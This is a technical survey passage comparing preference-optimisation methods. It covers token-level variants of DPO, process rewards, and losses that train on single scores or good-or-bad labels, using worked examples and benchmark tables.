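The earlier two-token example shows the size of the problem. The reference policy is uniform, β is 1, and the second "a" in "aa" earns a reward of 2. The log partition function, log Z, is 1.434 after an opening "a" and zero after an opening "b". If the policy chooses each token only for its own reward, the log-ratio for "aa" exceeds that for "bb" by 0.566, whereas the true difference in reward is 2. The missing 1.434 is log Z. Raters would choose "aa" 88 per cent of the time, but these log-ratios imply 64 per cent.

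Ordinary DPO avoids this because a token's value includes the value of everything that may follow it, so the 1.434 cancels at the next token. A penalty that depends on the token being scored prevents that cancellation.

### A divergence term for every token

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, get rid of Z(s) inside each partial text instead of across the two answers. Their method, TDPO, works with a token's advantage, meaning how much better it is than the reference policy's average choice at the same point. All the tokens available at that point share the same Z(s), so subtracting the average removes it:

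advantage = β log( π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) + β KL( π_ref(·|s) ‖ π(·|s) ).

Adding this up over an answer gives the usual implicit reward plus β times D(y), the sum of the divergences at every token of y. The loss becomes

−log σ( r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l) + β D(y_w) − β D(y_l) ).

TDPO needs no extra labels, but its target policy differs slightly from the full optimum. Its advantage function assumes that the reference policy will write the rest of the answer. In the two-token example, the reference policy follows an opening "a" with another "a" only half the time, so TDPO values the opening at 1 instead of 1.434. Its best policy opens with "a" 73 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent under the full optimum, and its mean reward is 1.29 instead of 1.42. After the penalty for drift, the difference is small (0.937 against 0.954).

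Zeng and colleagues designed TDPO after noticing that DPO drifts faster on rejected answers than on preferred ones. They report that TDPO balances reward and diversity better than DPO on film reviews and dialogue. Li and colleagues later found less favourable results on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult queries on which a judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4's. With the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2, TDPO won 25.9 per cent of comparisons and DPO won 29.4. With the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, TDPO won 23.4 per cent, less than both DPO (25.9) and the untrained model (25.4). Li and colleagues were promoting a rival method, though they tuned the settings of every method they compared. TDPO only changes how drift is counted and doesn't use any feedback about which tokens matter.

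### Weights for tokens and sentences

*TGDPO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses token-level feedback by replacing DPO's β with β f(r̂), where r̂ is a reward for the token and f is a positive function. The policy can then move further from the reference policy on some tokens than on others. In practice, the token rewards come from a model already trained with DPO, so the method needs a second training run but no new labels. Zhu and colleagues report gains over DPO of up to 6.2 points on AlpacaEval 2, 4.3 on Arena-Hard and 7.5 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions marked by a judge model.

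They also derive a result for removing the partition functions. Zhao and colleagues, who use similar weights, concede that these terms generally don't cancel and describe their own loss as an approximation. Their method, Se-DPO, recalculates the weights throughout training. A small network sets each weight from the size of the token's implicit reward and from how uncertain the reference policy was at that point, and the weights in each answer average one. The loss is

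−log σ( Σ c_t r̂_t − Σ c′_t r̂′_t ),

where c_t and r̂_t are the weights and implicit rewards of the winner's tokens, and c′_t and r̂′_t are those of the loser's.

The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B. The model generated its own answers, and a separate reward model selected the preferred ones.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Arena-Hard win rate | MT-Bench score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
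| Before preference training | 30.6% | 21.4% | 7.9 |
| DPO | 40.8% | 36.2% | 8.2 |
| Fixed token weights | 41.2% | 38.3% | 8.1 |
| TGDPO | 42.5% | 40.5% | 7.9 |
| Se-DPO | 50.6% | 43.3% | 6.9 |

Se-DPO has by far the highest AlpacaEval score, but its MT-Bench score is one point lower than before preference training. When a different model picked the winners, the MT-Bench score fell by half a point, to 7.4. It didn't fall with two smaller models. The AlpacaEval figures are also win rates that aren't adjusted for length. Se-DPO clearly changes the model more than DPO does, but it's hard to call the result better in every respect.

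One argument for weights is that they prevent unnecessary drift from the reference policy. *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that DPO drifts on unimportant tokens, which increases KL divergence without increasing reward. The exact optimum has no such drift. In the two-token example, no continuation of an opening "b" can earn a reward, so the optimal policy leaves both next-token probabilities at 0.5. Any unnecessary drift therefore comes from imperfect training, and only experiments can show whether weights reduce it.

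2D-DPO gets its weights from outside the model. GPT-4o scores every sentence for helpfulness, correctness, safety, completeness and clarity, and a weighted average of these scores multiplies the log-ratios of the sentence's tokens. The method then matches the highest-scoring sentences of the winner with the lowest-scoring sentences of the loser and adds up a separate loss for each match:

−Σ log σ( β u_k L_k − β u′_k L′_k ).

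Here L_k is the log-ratio of the winner's k-th chosen sentence and u_k is its score, while L′_k and u′_k are the same quantities for the loser's k-th chosen sentence. The matched sentences usually follow different text, so their partition functions don't cancel.

This feedback requires 100 scores for two answers of ten sentences each, whereas DPO needs one preference judgement. It raised the Arena-Hard win rate from DPO's 29.4 to 30.3 per cent with Qwen2 and from 25.9 to 27.0 per cent with Llama 3, but the reported confidence intervals extend about two points either way, so neither gain is certain. Using only the helpfulness scores, a fifth of the total, gave win rates of 29.8 and 26.7 per cent, which preserved a little under half of the gain with Qwen2 and nearly three quarters with Llama 3.

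### Training on a third of the tokens

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, drop most tokens from the loss altogether. When they had GPT-4 score the tokens in an instruction-following data set, about 36 per cent of the tokens in preferred answers held 80 per cent of the total reward. Their method, SePO, finds such tokens more cheaply. DPO trains a small model on ordinary preference pairs, and that model's log-ratios rank the tokens of every answer. SePO keeps the top 30 per cent in each winner and the bottom 30 per cent in each loser, then trains a larger policy with the loss

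−log σ( γ A_w − γ A_l ),

where A_w and A_l are the policy's average log-probabilities for the chosen tokens of the winner and the loser, and γ is a constant. This loss has no reference policy, so it no longer leads to the KL-penalised optimum.

SePO had the highest Arena-Hard win rate for all five policies tested. With the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, it reached 15.5 per cent, compared with 13.5 for DPO and 12.0 before training. SimPO, a 2024 method, is a better baseline than DPO for judging the choice of tokens, because its loss is closer to SePO's. It also averages log-probabilities and drops the reference policy, but it keeps every token and adds a margin. It scored 14.7 per cent. Across the five policies, SePO's lead over SimPO ranged from 0.7 to 2.9 points. With 500 queries, a win rate of 15 per cent has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

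Better evidence comes from changing the small model that picks the tokens. The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia's length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate was 9.15 points higher when a 1.4-billion-parameter model picked the tokens than when a 70-million-parameter model did. The policy, the loss and the share of tokens picked were the same, so the difference must come from which tokens were chosen. Poor choices left the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy worse than it started when the small model had trained on less than about 70 per cent of the preference data.

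These results show that DPO's token scores contain usable information and that a weak model's scores contain much less, but not that the scores mark the words a rater cared about. Yang and colleagues suggest that part of the benefit comes from leaving out end markers in answers that stop in the wrong place, which would help with length even if the scores carried no information about content. SePO was less successful in maths and programming, where it came first in only 40 per cent of comparisons. Yang and colleagues think a model trained on scattered tokens may fail to learn the connected reasoning these tasks require.

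### Comparing single steps

Step-DPO, a 2024 method for mathematical reasoning, avoids the partition-function problem by choosing different pairs. It keeps a solution up to its first wrong step and compares that step with a correct one in the same place. The loss is

−log σ( β log( π_θ(s_w|x, p) / π_ref(s_w|x, p) ) − β log( π_θ(s_l|x, p) / π_ref(s_l|x, p) ) ),

where p is the shared beginning, s_w is the correct step and s_l is the wrong one. This is the ordinary DPO loss with a longer prompt. Both steps start from the same text, so they have the same partition function and it cancels. Unlike plain DPO, the method also leaves the sound opening of a failed solution alone.

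The cancellation is exact only if the label reflects everything the step leads to. Under the optimal-policy formula, a step is worth its own reward plus the value of the text it produces. A label that records only whether a step is valid can disagree with this, because a valid step may not help reach a solution, and a small slip may be one the model usually corrects. The two kinds of label will mostly agree on plain arithmetic errors, which makes maths well suited to the method.

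Someone also has to find the first error. Yang and colleagues list labelling by people or strong language models among the expensive ways to identify the important parts of an answer. Another way is to generate many continuations from each step and count how many reach the right result. This comes closer to the step's real value, but it requires generating a lot of text.

### Learning a value function beside the policy

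OREO, another 2024 method for multi-step reasoning, doesn't need anything to cancel. It trains a value function V alongside the policy and pushes both towards satisfying the soft Bellman equation. In its simplest form, the error to be squared and minimised at each token or step is

β log( π_θ(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) − r(s, a) − V(s′) + V(s).

At the optimum this is zero everywhere. In the two-token example, the opening "a" has no reward of its own, and its log-ratio of 0.479 matches the increase in value from 0.954 to 1.434, up to rounding. Since V(s) is now an explicit estimate, a single scored solution is enough and doesn't need to be paired with another. A failed attempt is also useful, because if V is high before a step and low after it, the equation lowers the probability of that step in particular.

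The results now depend on how accurate V is. If the network put the value after the opening "a" at 1 instead of 1.434, the target for that token's log-ratio would drop from 0.479 to 0.046, and the policy would hardly learn to prefer it. OREO provides credit assignment from whole-answer scores, but it requires training a value function, which DPO does not need. Xiong and colleagues faced the same trade-off when they proposed a value network for conversations with random replies.

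### Token scores for reinforcement learning

Developers can also use the token scores as rewards for reinforcement learning. Reinforced Token Optimization (2024) combines DPO's token rewards with PPO, so PPO gets a signal at every token instead of only at the end of the response. This requires no labels beyond the original comparisons.

In theory, optimising rewards taken from a DPO model adds nothing by itself, much as in Swamy and colleagues' theorem. With the same β and reference policy, the best policy for these rewards is the DPO model itself. Any improvement has to come from something else, such as a different penalty or an additional reward for the finished answer. When PPO is optimising that additional reward, the denser DPO rewards can still make a good policy easier to reach.

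Implicit process rewards, which Yuan and co-authors proposed in 2024, replace comparisons with correctness labels. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, and training one normally takes labels for individual steps. The implicit version needs only a label c for the finished solution, which is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. It trains a log-ratio with the loss

−c log σ(S) − (1 − c) log( 1 − σ(S) ), where S = Σ β log( π_φ(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ).

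Here π_φ is the reward model, and the sum runs over all tokens of the solution. A step's score is the sum of that step's terms alone. This could work because the sum telescopes. If the only reward comes at the end, the terms up to any point add up to the value at that point minus the value of the prompt.

PRIME (2025) keeps updating this reward model on the policy's new solutions during reinforcement learning. These updates need only an automatic check of the final answer, whereas an ordinary process reward model would need new step labels to keep up with the policy.

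Gao and colleagues compared these ideas on five sets of maths problems. Their reward model, IPVRM, is the log-ratio described earlier that is trained on partial solutions. The table gives average accuracy over eight attempts per problem. The columns for DPO scores and IPVRM show results for GRPO with those scores added to the correctness reward.

| Starting model | GRPO, correctness only | With DPO token scores | PRIME | With IPVRM |
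|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 14.5% | 14.0% | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 33.5% | 34.3% | 34.4% | 36.3% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 4.2% | 4.5% | 3.9% | 4.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 9.8% | 8.8% | 9.2% | 9.9% |

Denser rewards aren't always better than a single correctness check. DPO's token scores helped two of the models and hurt the other two. PRIME helped both Qwen models and slightly hurt both Llama models. IPVRM did best throughout, though it is Gao and colleagues' own method and its lead on the Llama models is small.

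### How accurate the step scores are

Gao and colleagues think the scores themselves are the problem, because the training loss constrains only their total. Suppose a correct solution has three steps and the total should be 3. The step scores could be 1, 1 and 1, or 0, 0 and 3, or 4, −2 and 1, and the loss would be the same. If every possible solution had a label, the requirement that probabilities add up to one would determine the step scores. With only a few labelled solutions per problem, they remain largely undetermined, and the model may give credit to formatting that happens to accompany correct answers.

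They tested this on ProcessBench, which measures how well a model finds the wrong step in a written solution. Q-RM in the table is an explicit reward model. The figures are F1 scores out of 100.

| Starting model | DPO scores | Implicit process rewards | Q-RM | IPVRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 27.8 | 25.4 | 38.2 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 42.4 | 42.2 | 45.3 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 27.5 | 27.9 | 27.3 | 34.0 |
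| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 31.9 | 30.0 | 37.7 | 38.3 |

With the largest model, all three log-ratio rewards were about equally good at picking the best of several finished solutions, with average accuracies of 46.7, 46.7 and 46.8 per cent. They differed only in how well they located errors. A test on finished answers can therefore miss differences in how accurately rewards assess individual steps.

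Part of the gap comes from a change of format, since the rewards were trained on solutions with labelled actions such as "assess" and "verify", and ProcessBench solutions are written differently. This fits the implicit reward's known reliance on surface tokens. But IPVRM is also a log-ratio and was trained on the same kind of solutions, so its training target, which covers every partial solution, must matter too.

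Even that target requires choosing how much weight to give each part of a solution. When Gao and colleagues gave more weight to the early parts, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model became better at finding errors, with an F1 score of 40.1, but worse at picking finished answers. Giving more weight to the late parts had the opposite effect. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) also describes token-level process rewards as noisy, because it is difficult to spread a single outcome over so many tokens.

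Token scores can also come from an explicit process reward model. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) introduces P2T, which estimates how much a step's score would change if a given token were replaced with a blank. It uses a gradient approximation to compute the estimates for all tokens in one forward and one backward pass. With GRPO, these rewards matched the best accuracy of outcome-only training in a third to a quarter of the training steps. P2T trains no new reward model, but it needs an existing one that is reliable on the task. The sign of each estimate shows whether a token raised or lowered the score, but the paper leaves its use to future work.

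## Experiments with scores, single labels and checkable answers

Much feedback rates a single answer. For example, a user clicks thumbs-up, a program passes seven of its ten tests, or a reward model returns a number. DPO can't use these ratings directly because its loss needs two answers to the same prompt. Developers can convert the ratings into pairs, which discards information, or keep them as they are and handle the partition function Z(x), which no longer cancels.

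The earlier example helps compare these options. Its three completions, A, B and C, have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 1, 2 and 0. At β = 1, log Z is about 1.329 and the optimal policy gives B a probability of 0.587.

### What pairing throws away

The simplest way to make a pair is to call the higher-scoring answer the winner. Scores of 2 and 1 then produce the same training pair as scores of 10 and 0.1. This also makes every preference certain, and Azar and colleagues showed that the KL penalty stops working in that case. In the example, DPO would move towards always answering B, at any β, instead of stopping at 0.587.

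Developers can avoid this by drawing the winner at random with the Bradley–Terry probability, so that B beats A in 73.1 per cent of draws. The size of the gap is then reflected only in how often B wins. Estimating the gap with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 500 draws on that one pair, whereas subtracting the two scores gives it exactly.

Preference pairs also don't show how good the answers are in absolute terms. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, point out that both answers in a pair may be better than anything the model currently writes. Even then, DPO pushes down the probability of the rejected answer.

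Pass-or-fail rewards may not produce a preference pair, because a pair needs one answer that passes and one that fails. If a model solves a problem one time in ten, two sampled answers get the same mark 82 per cent of the time, and even 16 answers all fail 18.5 per cent of the time.

GRPO has this last weakness too. *It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) notes that the model learns nothing from a group of answers that are all right or all wrong, because their advantages are all zero. GRPO also loses some of the magnitude when it normalises the scores within a group. In a group of two, scores of 1 and 2 become −1 and +1, and so do scores of 0.1 and 10. Larger groups keep the relative spacing but not the scale. Scores of 0, 1 and 10 become −0.82, −0.59 and 1.41, and so do scores of 0, 0.1 and 1.

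For pass-or-fail rewards, the standard deviation of a group with k right answers out of G is √(k(G − k)) / G. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* shows that this quantity also sets the size of GRPO's update. With 16 answers, it is 0.5 when half are right and 0.24 when only one is. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which squares these values to 0.25 and 0.06, so lopsided groups count for less. Another variant, DAPO, discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong.

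### Why a single score brings back Z(x)

The optimal-policy formula gives every completion a target for its implicit reward:

β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) = r(x, y) − β log Z(x).

The obvious way to train on a single score is to minimise the squared difference between the two sides. In the example, the targets are the implicit rewards found earlier (−0.329 for A, 0.671 for B and −1.329 for C). A developer who ignored Z(x) would use 1, 2 and 0 instead, which would require probabilities that add up to 3.776, the value of Z(x), rather than 1. No policy can meet those targets, so training would end in a compromise that depends on which answers are in the data.

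If the targets are right, this loss has an advantage over DPO's because it fixes the probability of each recorded answer, not only the gap between two of them. The probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers therefore can't both fall without the loss rising.

### Regressing on differences

One solution is to keep the pairs but replace the verdict with the difference in scores. This is the approach of Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*. Their loss for two answers y and y′ is

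( β log( π_θ(y|x) / π_t(y|x) ) − β log( π_θ(y′|x) / π_t(y′|x) ) − r(x, y) + r(x, y′) )²,

where π_t is the policy at the start of the current round. Z(x) cancels as it does in DPO. For B and A, the log-ratios at the optimum differ by 0.671 + 0.329 = 1, which matches the difference in reward.

Each round of REBEL samples one answer from the current policy and a second from either the same policy or an existing data set. A reward function scores both answers, and the policy is trained to fit the difference between the scores. REBEL therefore doesn't need PPO's value function or clipping. Gao and colleagues prove that if the fit in each round is good, the final policy can compete with any policy that the collected data cover. They also show that natural policy gradient, an older reinforcement-learning method, is equivalent to solving REBEL's regression approximately with a single step.

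Because π_t changes each round, β no longer limits the total drift from the original model. Two rounds at β = 1 lead to the same optimum as one round at β = 0.5, and in the example they raise B's probability to 0.81. Over many rounds, REBEL approaches plain reward maximisation unless the reward itself includes a penalty for drifting from the original model.

Gao and colleagues report that REBEL outperformed PPO and DPO when training a 6.9-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. An eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained with REBEL reached a length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 30.1 per cent. In image generation, REBEL learned faster than PPO but reached similar final performance.

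Reward distillation, which Fisch and co-authors proposed in 2024, applies the same squared error to a fixed set of pairs and a fixed reference policy. Developers first train a reward model to score both answers in each pair, and the policy then learns to reproduce the difference between the scores. No one has to label these pairs, and the policy generates no text during training. The targets are finite, so the gap between two answers can't grow without limit as it can under DPO. Fisch and co-authors also describe a cautious version that uses several reward models and report that it performs better when the preference data are biased.

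Keeping the size of the score gap between responses doesn't seem to be enough to beat DPO. Matrenok and colleagues ran a single round of REBEL on fixed data, which makes it nearly the same as reward distillation, and gave DPO pairs labelled by the same reward model. REBEL scored lower than DPO in three of four chat comparisons and tied in the other. It also solved fewer programming problems, with an average pass rate of 26.1 per cent against DPO's 30.2. REBEL is designed to draw fresh samples between rounds, so this experiment doesn't test the full method. But if the score gap were the main source of REBEL's advantage, some of that advantage should have appeared here.

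### Learning Z(x) as a value

With only one answer per prompt, there is nothing to subtract. DRO, which Richemond and co-authors introduced in 2024, trains a second network V(x) to supply the missing term. The loss is

( r(x, y) − V(x) − β log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) )²,

and at the optimum V(x) equals β log Z(x). DRO needs only a stored answer with a score. In their own tests on UltraFeedback with T5 models, Richemond and co-authors found that it did better than KTO, a method for single good-or-bad labels.

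One score doesn't determine both unknowns, however. Suppose the only stored answer to the example prompt is B, with a score of 2. The loss is zero if V is 1.329 and B's log-ratio is 0.671. It is also zero if V is 2 and the policy doesn't change, or if V is 1 and B's probability rises to 0.815. The right V has to come from other answers to the same prompt, or from what the network has learned on similar prompts. Matrenok and colleagues left DRO out of their comparison because training two networks together gives up the simplicity of direct methods, and because no open implementation existed.

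### Estimating Z(x) from samples

Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over answers from the reference policy, so another option is to estimate it from a sample of those answers. In the example, a sample of A, A, B and C gives an estimate of 1.240 for log Z, close to the true value of 1.329. But a sample of four contains no B 24 per cent of the time, and with A, A, A and C the estimate drops to 0.828.

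A small β makes this much worse because the exponential then gives the best answers much more weight. At β = 0.1, the correct value of β log Z is 1.880, and the optimal policy makes A more than 6,000 times less likely than before. The sample without B gives an estimate of only 0.971, which would make A slightly more likely. Matrenok and colleagues work out the general case for normally distributed rewards with a standard deviation of 1. At β = 0.1, a usable estimate takes about e¹⁰⁰ samples per prompt, a 44-digit number.

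Z(x) is easier to estimate for pass-or-fail rewards because they have an upper limit. If the reference policy solves a problem with probability p, then Z(x) = 1 − p + p e^(1/β), so the developer only has to estimate p. Estimating p still takes thousands of attempts for a problem that the policy solves one time in a thousand.

Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5, a 2025 reasoning model, was trained with the same squared loss but a much cruder estimate of β log Z. In each round, the current policy serves as the reference and generates several answers, and their average reward is the estimate. This approximation is good when β is large and poor when β is small. In the example, the average is 1.1, but the correct value at β = 0.1 is 1.880.

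The error matters less than one might expect, because the answers are fresh. Averaged over answers from the current policy, the gradient of log π is zero, since the probabilities always add up to one. Subtracting the same number from every target for a prompt therefore doesn't change the average update. It only changes how noisy the update is. What remains, up to a constant factor, is the average of

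( r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ) ∇log π(y|x),

which is the ordinary policy gradient of the KL-penalised objective. Matrenok and colleagues make the same observation about their own loss. The result is exact for the first update after sampling and becomes approximate as the policy moves away from the answers it was trained on. With stored answers from elsewhere it doesn't hold, and a wrong Z(x) pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

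The term that makes it difficult to train directly on single scores matters mainly when the data are old. Kimi's published benchmark scores can't show how much the loss contributed, because they reflect the whole training recipe.

A*-PO, which Brantley and co-authors proposed in 2025, estimates β log Z(x) before training, using the rewards of several answers that the reference policy writes to each prompt. During training, the policy writes one new answer per prompt, and the loss is the squared distance to its target. Brantley and co-authors report accuracy on maths benchmarks similar to that of PPO, GRPO and REBEL, while cutting training time by up to half and peak memory by over 30 per cent.

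Estimating Z(x) in advance also avoids losing the training signal when every answer in a group gets the same reward. If two of eight reference answers to a problem were right and β is 1, the estimate of log Z is 0.357. A new right answer then has a target of 0.643 and a wrong one has a target of −0.357, regardless of what else the policy would have written. Kimi's loss instead uses the average reward of the same group, so when every answer fails, every reward equals the average and there is no signal.

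### Replacing the score with its rank

Matrenok and colleagues avoid estimating Z(x) by changing the reward so that Z(x) has a known value. Their method, quantile reward policy optimisation (QRPO), replaces an answer's score with q, the share of reference answers to the same prompt that score no higher. An answer with q = 0.9 scores at least as high as 90 per cent of the reference policy's answers.

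Z(x) depends only on how the rewards of reference answers are distributed. If scores vary continuously, q is spread evenly between 0 and 1 by definition, since exactly 30 per cent of reference answers have a q below 0.3, and so on. The average therefore becomes an integral:

Z = ∫₀¹ e^(q/β) dq = β( e^(1/β) − 1 ).

This is the same number for every prompt. The loss is

( q(x, y) − β log Z − β log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) )²,

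and it needs one stored answer at a time, its score, and a few scored reference answers to estimate q. A sample of n reference answers gives q a standard error of √(q(1 − q)/n), or 0.16 for a middling answer and ten samples. This is a tiny error compared with that of estimating Z(x) from normally distributed scores.

The constant β log Z acts as a threshold. At β = 0.1 it is 0.77, so training at first makes an answer more likely only if it beats 77 per cent of the reference policy's answers. At β = 0.01 the threshold is 0.95. In one preference data set, the preferred answers had an average q of 0.91 and the rejected ones 0.45. The preferred answers became more likely at β = 0.1, but at β = 0.01 and below both kinds became less likely, because 0.91 was below the threshold. The fixed threshold makes it possible to predict when a good answer will lose probability, but doesn't prevent it. Matrenok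 and colleagues found that runs in which both kinds became less likely could improve quickly and then deteriorate sharply, since nothing in the loss controls where the lost probability goes.

QRPO doesn't keep the magnitude of a score either. In the example, C, A and B have quantiles of 0.2, 0.7 and 1. If B's reward were 10 instead of 2, its quantile would still be 1. QRPO does preserve an answer's standing relative to the reference policy, which a pair doesn't record. Developers can change the shape of the rewards by applying a function f to q and replacing the integral with ∫₀¹ e^(f(q)/β) dq, but the result is a shape they have chosen, not the original one.

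The example also shows that the formula fails when there are only three possible scores, because q isn't evenly spread. The true log Z for these quantiles is 0.726, but the formula gives 0.541. Pass-or-fail rewards are the extreme case. If the reference policy solves a problem with probability p, a pass has a quantile of 1 and a failure has a quantile of 1 − p, so the gap between them is p. When p is 0.01 and β is 0.1, the optimal policy raises the odds of a right answer by only about 10 per cent. Matrenok and colleagues derive a version of the formula for rewards with few possible values, using how often each value occurs, but they didn't test it. Their programming experiment used the share of tests passed, which they could treat as continuous.

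The table gives their main results. The chat figures are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the programming figures are average test pass rates on LeetCode problems. One reward model scored all the chat data and selected the preferred responses for DPO and SimPO.

| Model and data | Before | DPO | SimPO | REBEL, one round | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 18.1% | 47.7% | 49.2% | 46.3% | 50.6% |
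| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 18.1% | 39.4% | 47.0% | 39.5% | 49.8% |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 27.6% | 42.1% | 44.0% | 40.7% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 27.2% | 38.8% | 38.8% | 31.5% | 38.8% |
| Llama 8B, LeetCode | 20.9% | 30.2% | 22.3% | 26.1% | 32.7% |

The comparison is careful by the field's standards, since each method got the same search over settings, with 225 trained models. QRPO came first or tied for first every time, but it clearly beat DPO only with Llama on UltraFeedback. On LeetCode it led DPO by 2.5 points, with reported uncertainties of 1.0 for QRPO and 1.4 for DPO. Even on LeetCode, where the natural feedback is a number, DPO got most of the available improvement from pairs alone.

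Matrenok and colleagues also found that DPO and SimPO policies assigned higher implicit rewards to longer answers, while QRPO and REBEL policies showed little such trend. They suggest that converting the reward model's scores into preference pairs loses its correction for length. However, the Llama model trained with QRPO on UltraFeedback probably benefited from length too, since it won 65.6 per cent of comparisons before the adjustment for length and 49.8 per cent after it.

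### Labels that only mark good or bad

A thumbs-up has no scale at all. KTO, a 2024 method by Ethayarajh and co-authors, trains on such labels without pairing them. It takes its name from Kahneman and Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses against a reference point. The loss is

w₁( 1 − σ( r̂(x, y) − z ) ) for a good answer, and w₂( 1 − σ( z − r̂(x, y) ) ) for a bad one.

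Here r̂ is the implicit reward, the weights w₁ and w₂ can correct for an excess of one label, and the reference point z is β times the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy.

This choice of z removes Z(x) by comparing an answer's reward with the policy's average reward. Under the optimal policy, the average reward is β log Z(x) plus β times the KL divergence, which in the example is 1.329 + 0.205 = 1.534. B's reward is 0.466 above that average. Subtracting the reference point from B's implicit reward gives the same number, 0.671 − 0.205 = 0.466, without requiring Z(x).

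Measuring the divergence itself would require fresh samples, so KTO uses a rough substitute. It pairs each prompt in a batch with an answer to another prompt, averages the log-ratios, and uses the result as z for the whole batch. All the prompts then share one reference point, although the true value differs between them. The loss also doesn't lead to the KL-penalised optimum. If raters always mark B as good and the others as bad, the loss doesn't stop pushing B up at 0.587 or at any other value set by β.

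Ethayarajh and co-authors reported that KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. But Matrenok and colleagues left KTO out of their own comparison, partly because of the SimPO paper's later finding that KTO did worse than both DPO and SimPO.

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, found a way to reach single labels from the DPO loss itself. Let p be the share of raters who prefer the first of two answers, and let d be the gap between their implicit rewards. The average DPO loss on that pair can be split in two:

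−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d) = −( p − ½ ) d − ½ log( σ(d) σ(−d) ).

Only the first part on the right depends on the raters. Adding it up over all opponents gives each answer a score equal to its average win rate minus one half. If A, B and C are equally common in the data and can also be paired with themselves, their scores are 0, 0.204 and −0.204. The second part is smallest when the gap is zero, so it keeps the policy near the reference policy.

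When the loss contains a score for each answer, developers can replace that score with one from another source. Guo, Li and Chen use ratings or good-or-bad labels, after subtracting their average. If only B is labelled good, the scores are 2/3 for B and −1/3 for each of the others. They also multiply the second part of the loss by a constant α. At α = 4, B's log-ratio settles log 3 above the others, which raises its probability from 0.3 to 0.56. If α is 2 or less, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens and has no optimum, so developers have to choose α carefully.

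The second part uses no labels, so it can cover answers that no one has rated. Plain DPO computes it only on the recorded pairs, which is why the preferred and rejected answers in a pair can both lose probability. Covering every possible answer is infeasible, so the paper's method, PRO, groups all unrated answers into one "hyper response". Its probability is one minus the total probability of the rated answers, so computing it requires no sampling. This fixes the total probability of the unrated answers, but not how it is divided among them.

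Guo and colleagues report that PRO matched or outperformed DPO and the specialised methods on pairs, ratings and single labels. With one good label for every hundred bad ones, PRO performed about as well as it did with balanced labels. This evidence includes no results from independent groups.

### GRPO as a contrast between right and wrong answers

The two families meet most closely in pass-or-fail training. Suppose that a group of G answers contains m right ones and n wrong ones. GRPO's normalisation gives each right answer an advantage of √(n/m) and each wrong one −√(m/n). Leaving aside clipping and the KL penalty, the update is then

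( √(mn) / G ) × ( average of ∇log π over right answers − average of ∇log π over wrong answers ).

The difference between the two averages equals the average difference over all m × n pairs of a right and a wrong answer. DPO's update is also a weighted sum of such differences. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) states as a theorem that, for right-or-wrong rewards and unclipped updates on whole answers, the two gradients are sums of the same differences and differ only in their positive weights.

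However, DPO and GRPO weight their updates differently, and this affects where training ends. DPO's weight on a pair shrinks as the policy learns it, and with Bradley–Terry labels the updates balance out at the KL-penalised optimum. GRPO's weight depends only on how many answers in the group are right. Without a KL penalty, its updates continue until every answer is right or every group is unanimous. DPO's closed-form solution depends on the KL penalty, which Wu and colleagues leave out of their analysis because they regard it as a mere regulariser. The theorem covers only single training steps, so it doesn't show that the two methods reach the same policy.

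Wu and colleagues inferred from the link that if GRPO works by contrasting right answers with wrong ones, two answers per prompt should be enough, even though two scores give a very poor estimate of an average. In their version, 2-GRPO, the right answer gets an advantage of +1 and the wrong one −1 if the two answers differ in correctness, and both get 0 otherwise. Over many groups, a right answer to a problem with success rate p therefore gets an average advantage of 1 − p, and a wrong one −p. A large group would give the same values without the division by the standard deviation, so 2-GRPO behaves on average like Dr. GRPO.

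One experiment compared training with groups of two and 16 answers on maths problems, using models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Models trained with groups of two kept 98.1 per cent of the average performance of those trained with groups of 16, while generating an eighth as many answers and training for about a fifth of the time. The seven-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 47.2 per cent on MATH-500 to 75.2 with groups of two and 75.9 with groups of 16.

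Some losses were larger. On the AIME 2025 competition problems, one of the smaller models solved 56.4 per cent at least once in 32 attempts after training with groups of 16, but 46.8 per cent after training with groups of two. On very hard or very easy problems, the two answers in a pair are often both wrong or both right, and a variant that samples again in those cases did better in a longer run. Wu and colleagues leave continuous scores for future work.

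These results show that GRPO needs fewer answers per prompt than developers had assumed. DPO on stored pairs may not do as well, because 2-GRPO still generates new answers throughout training and checks each one.

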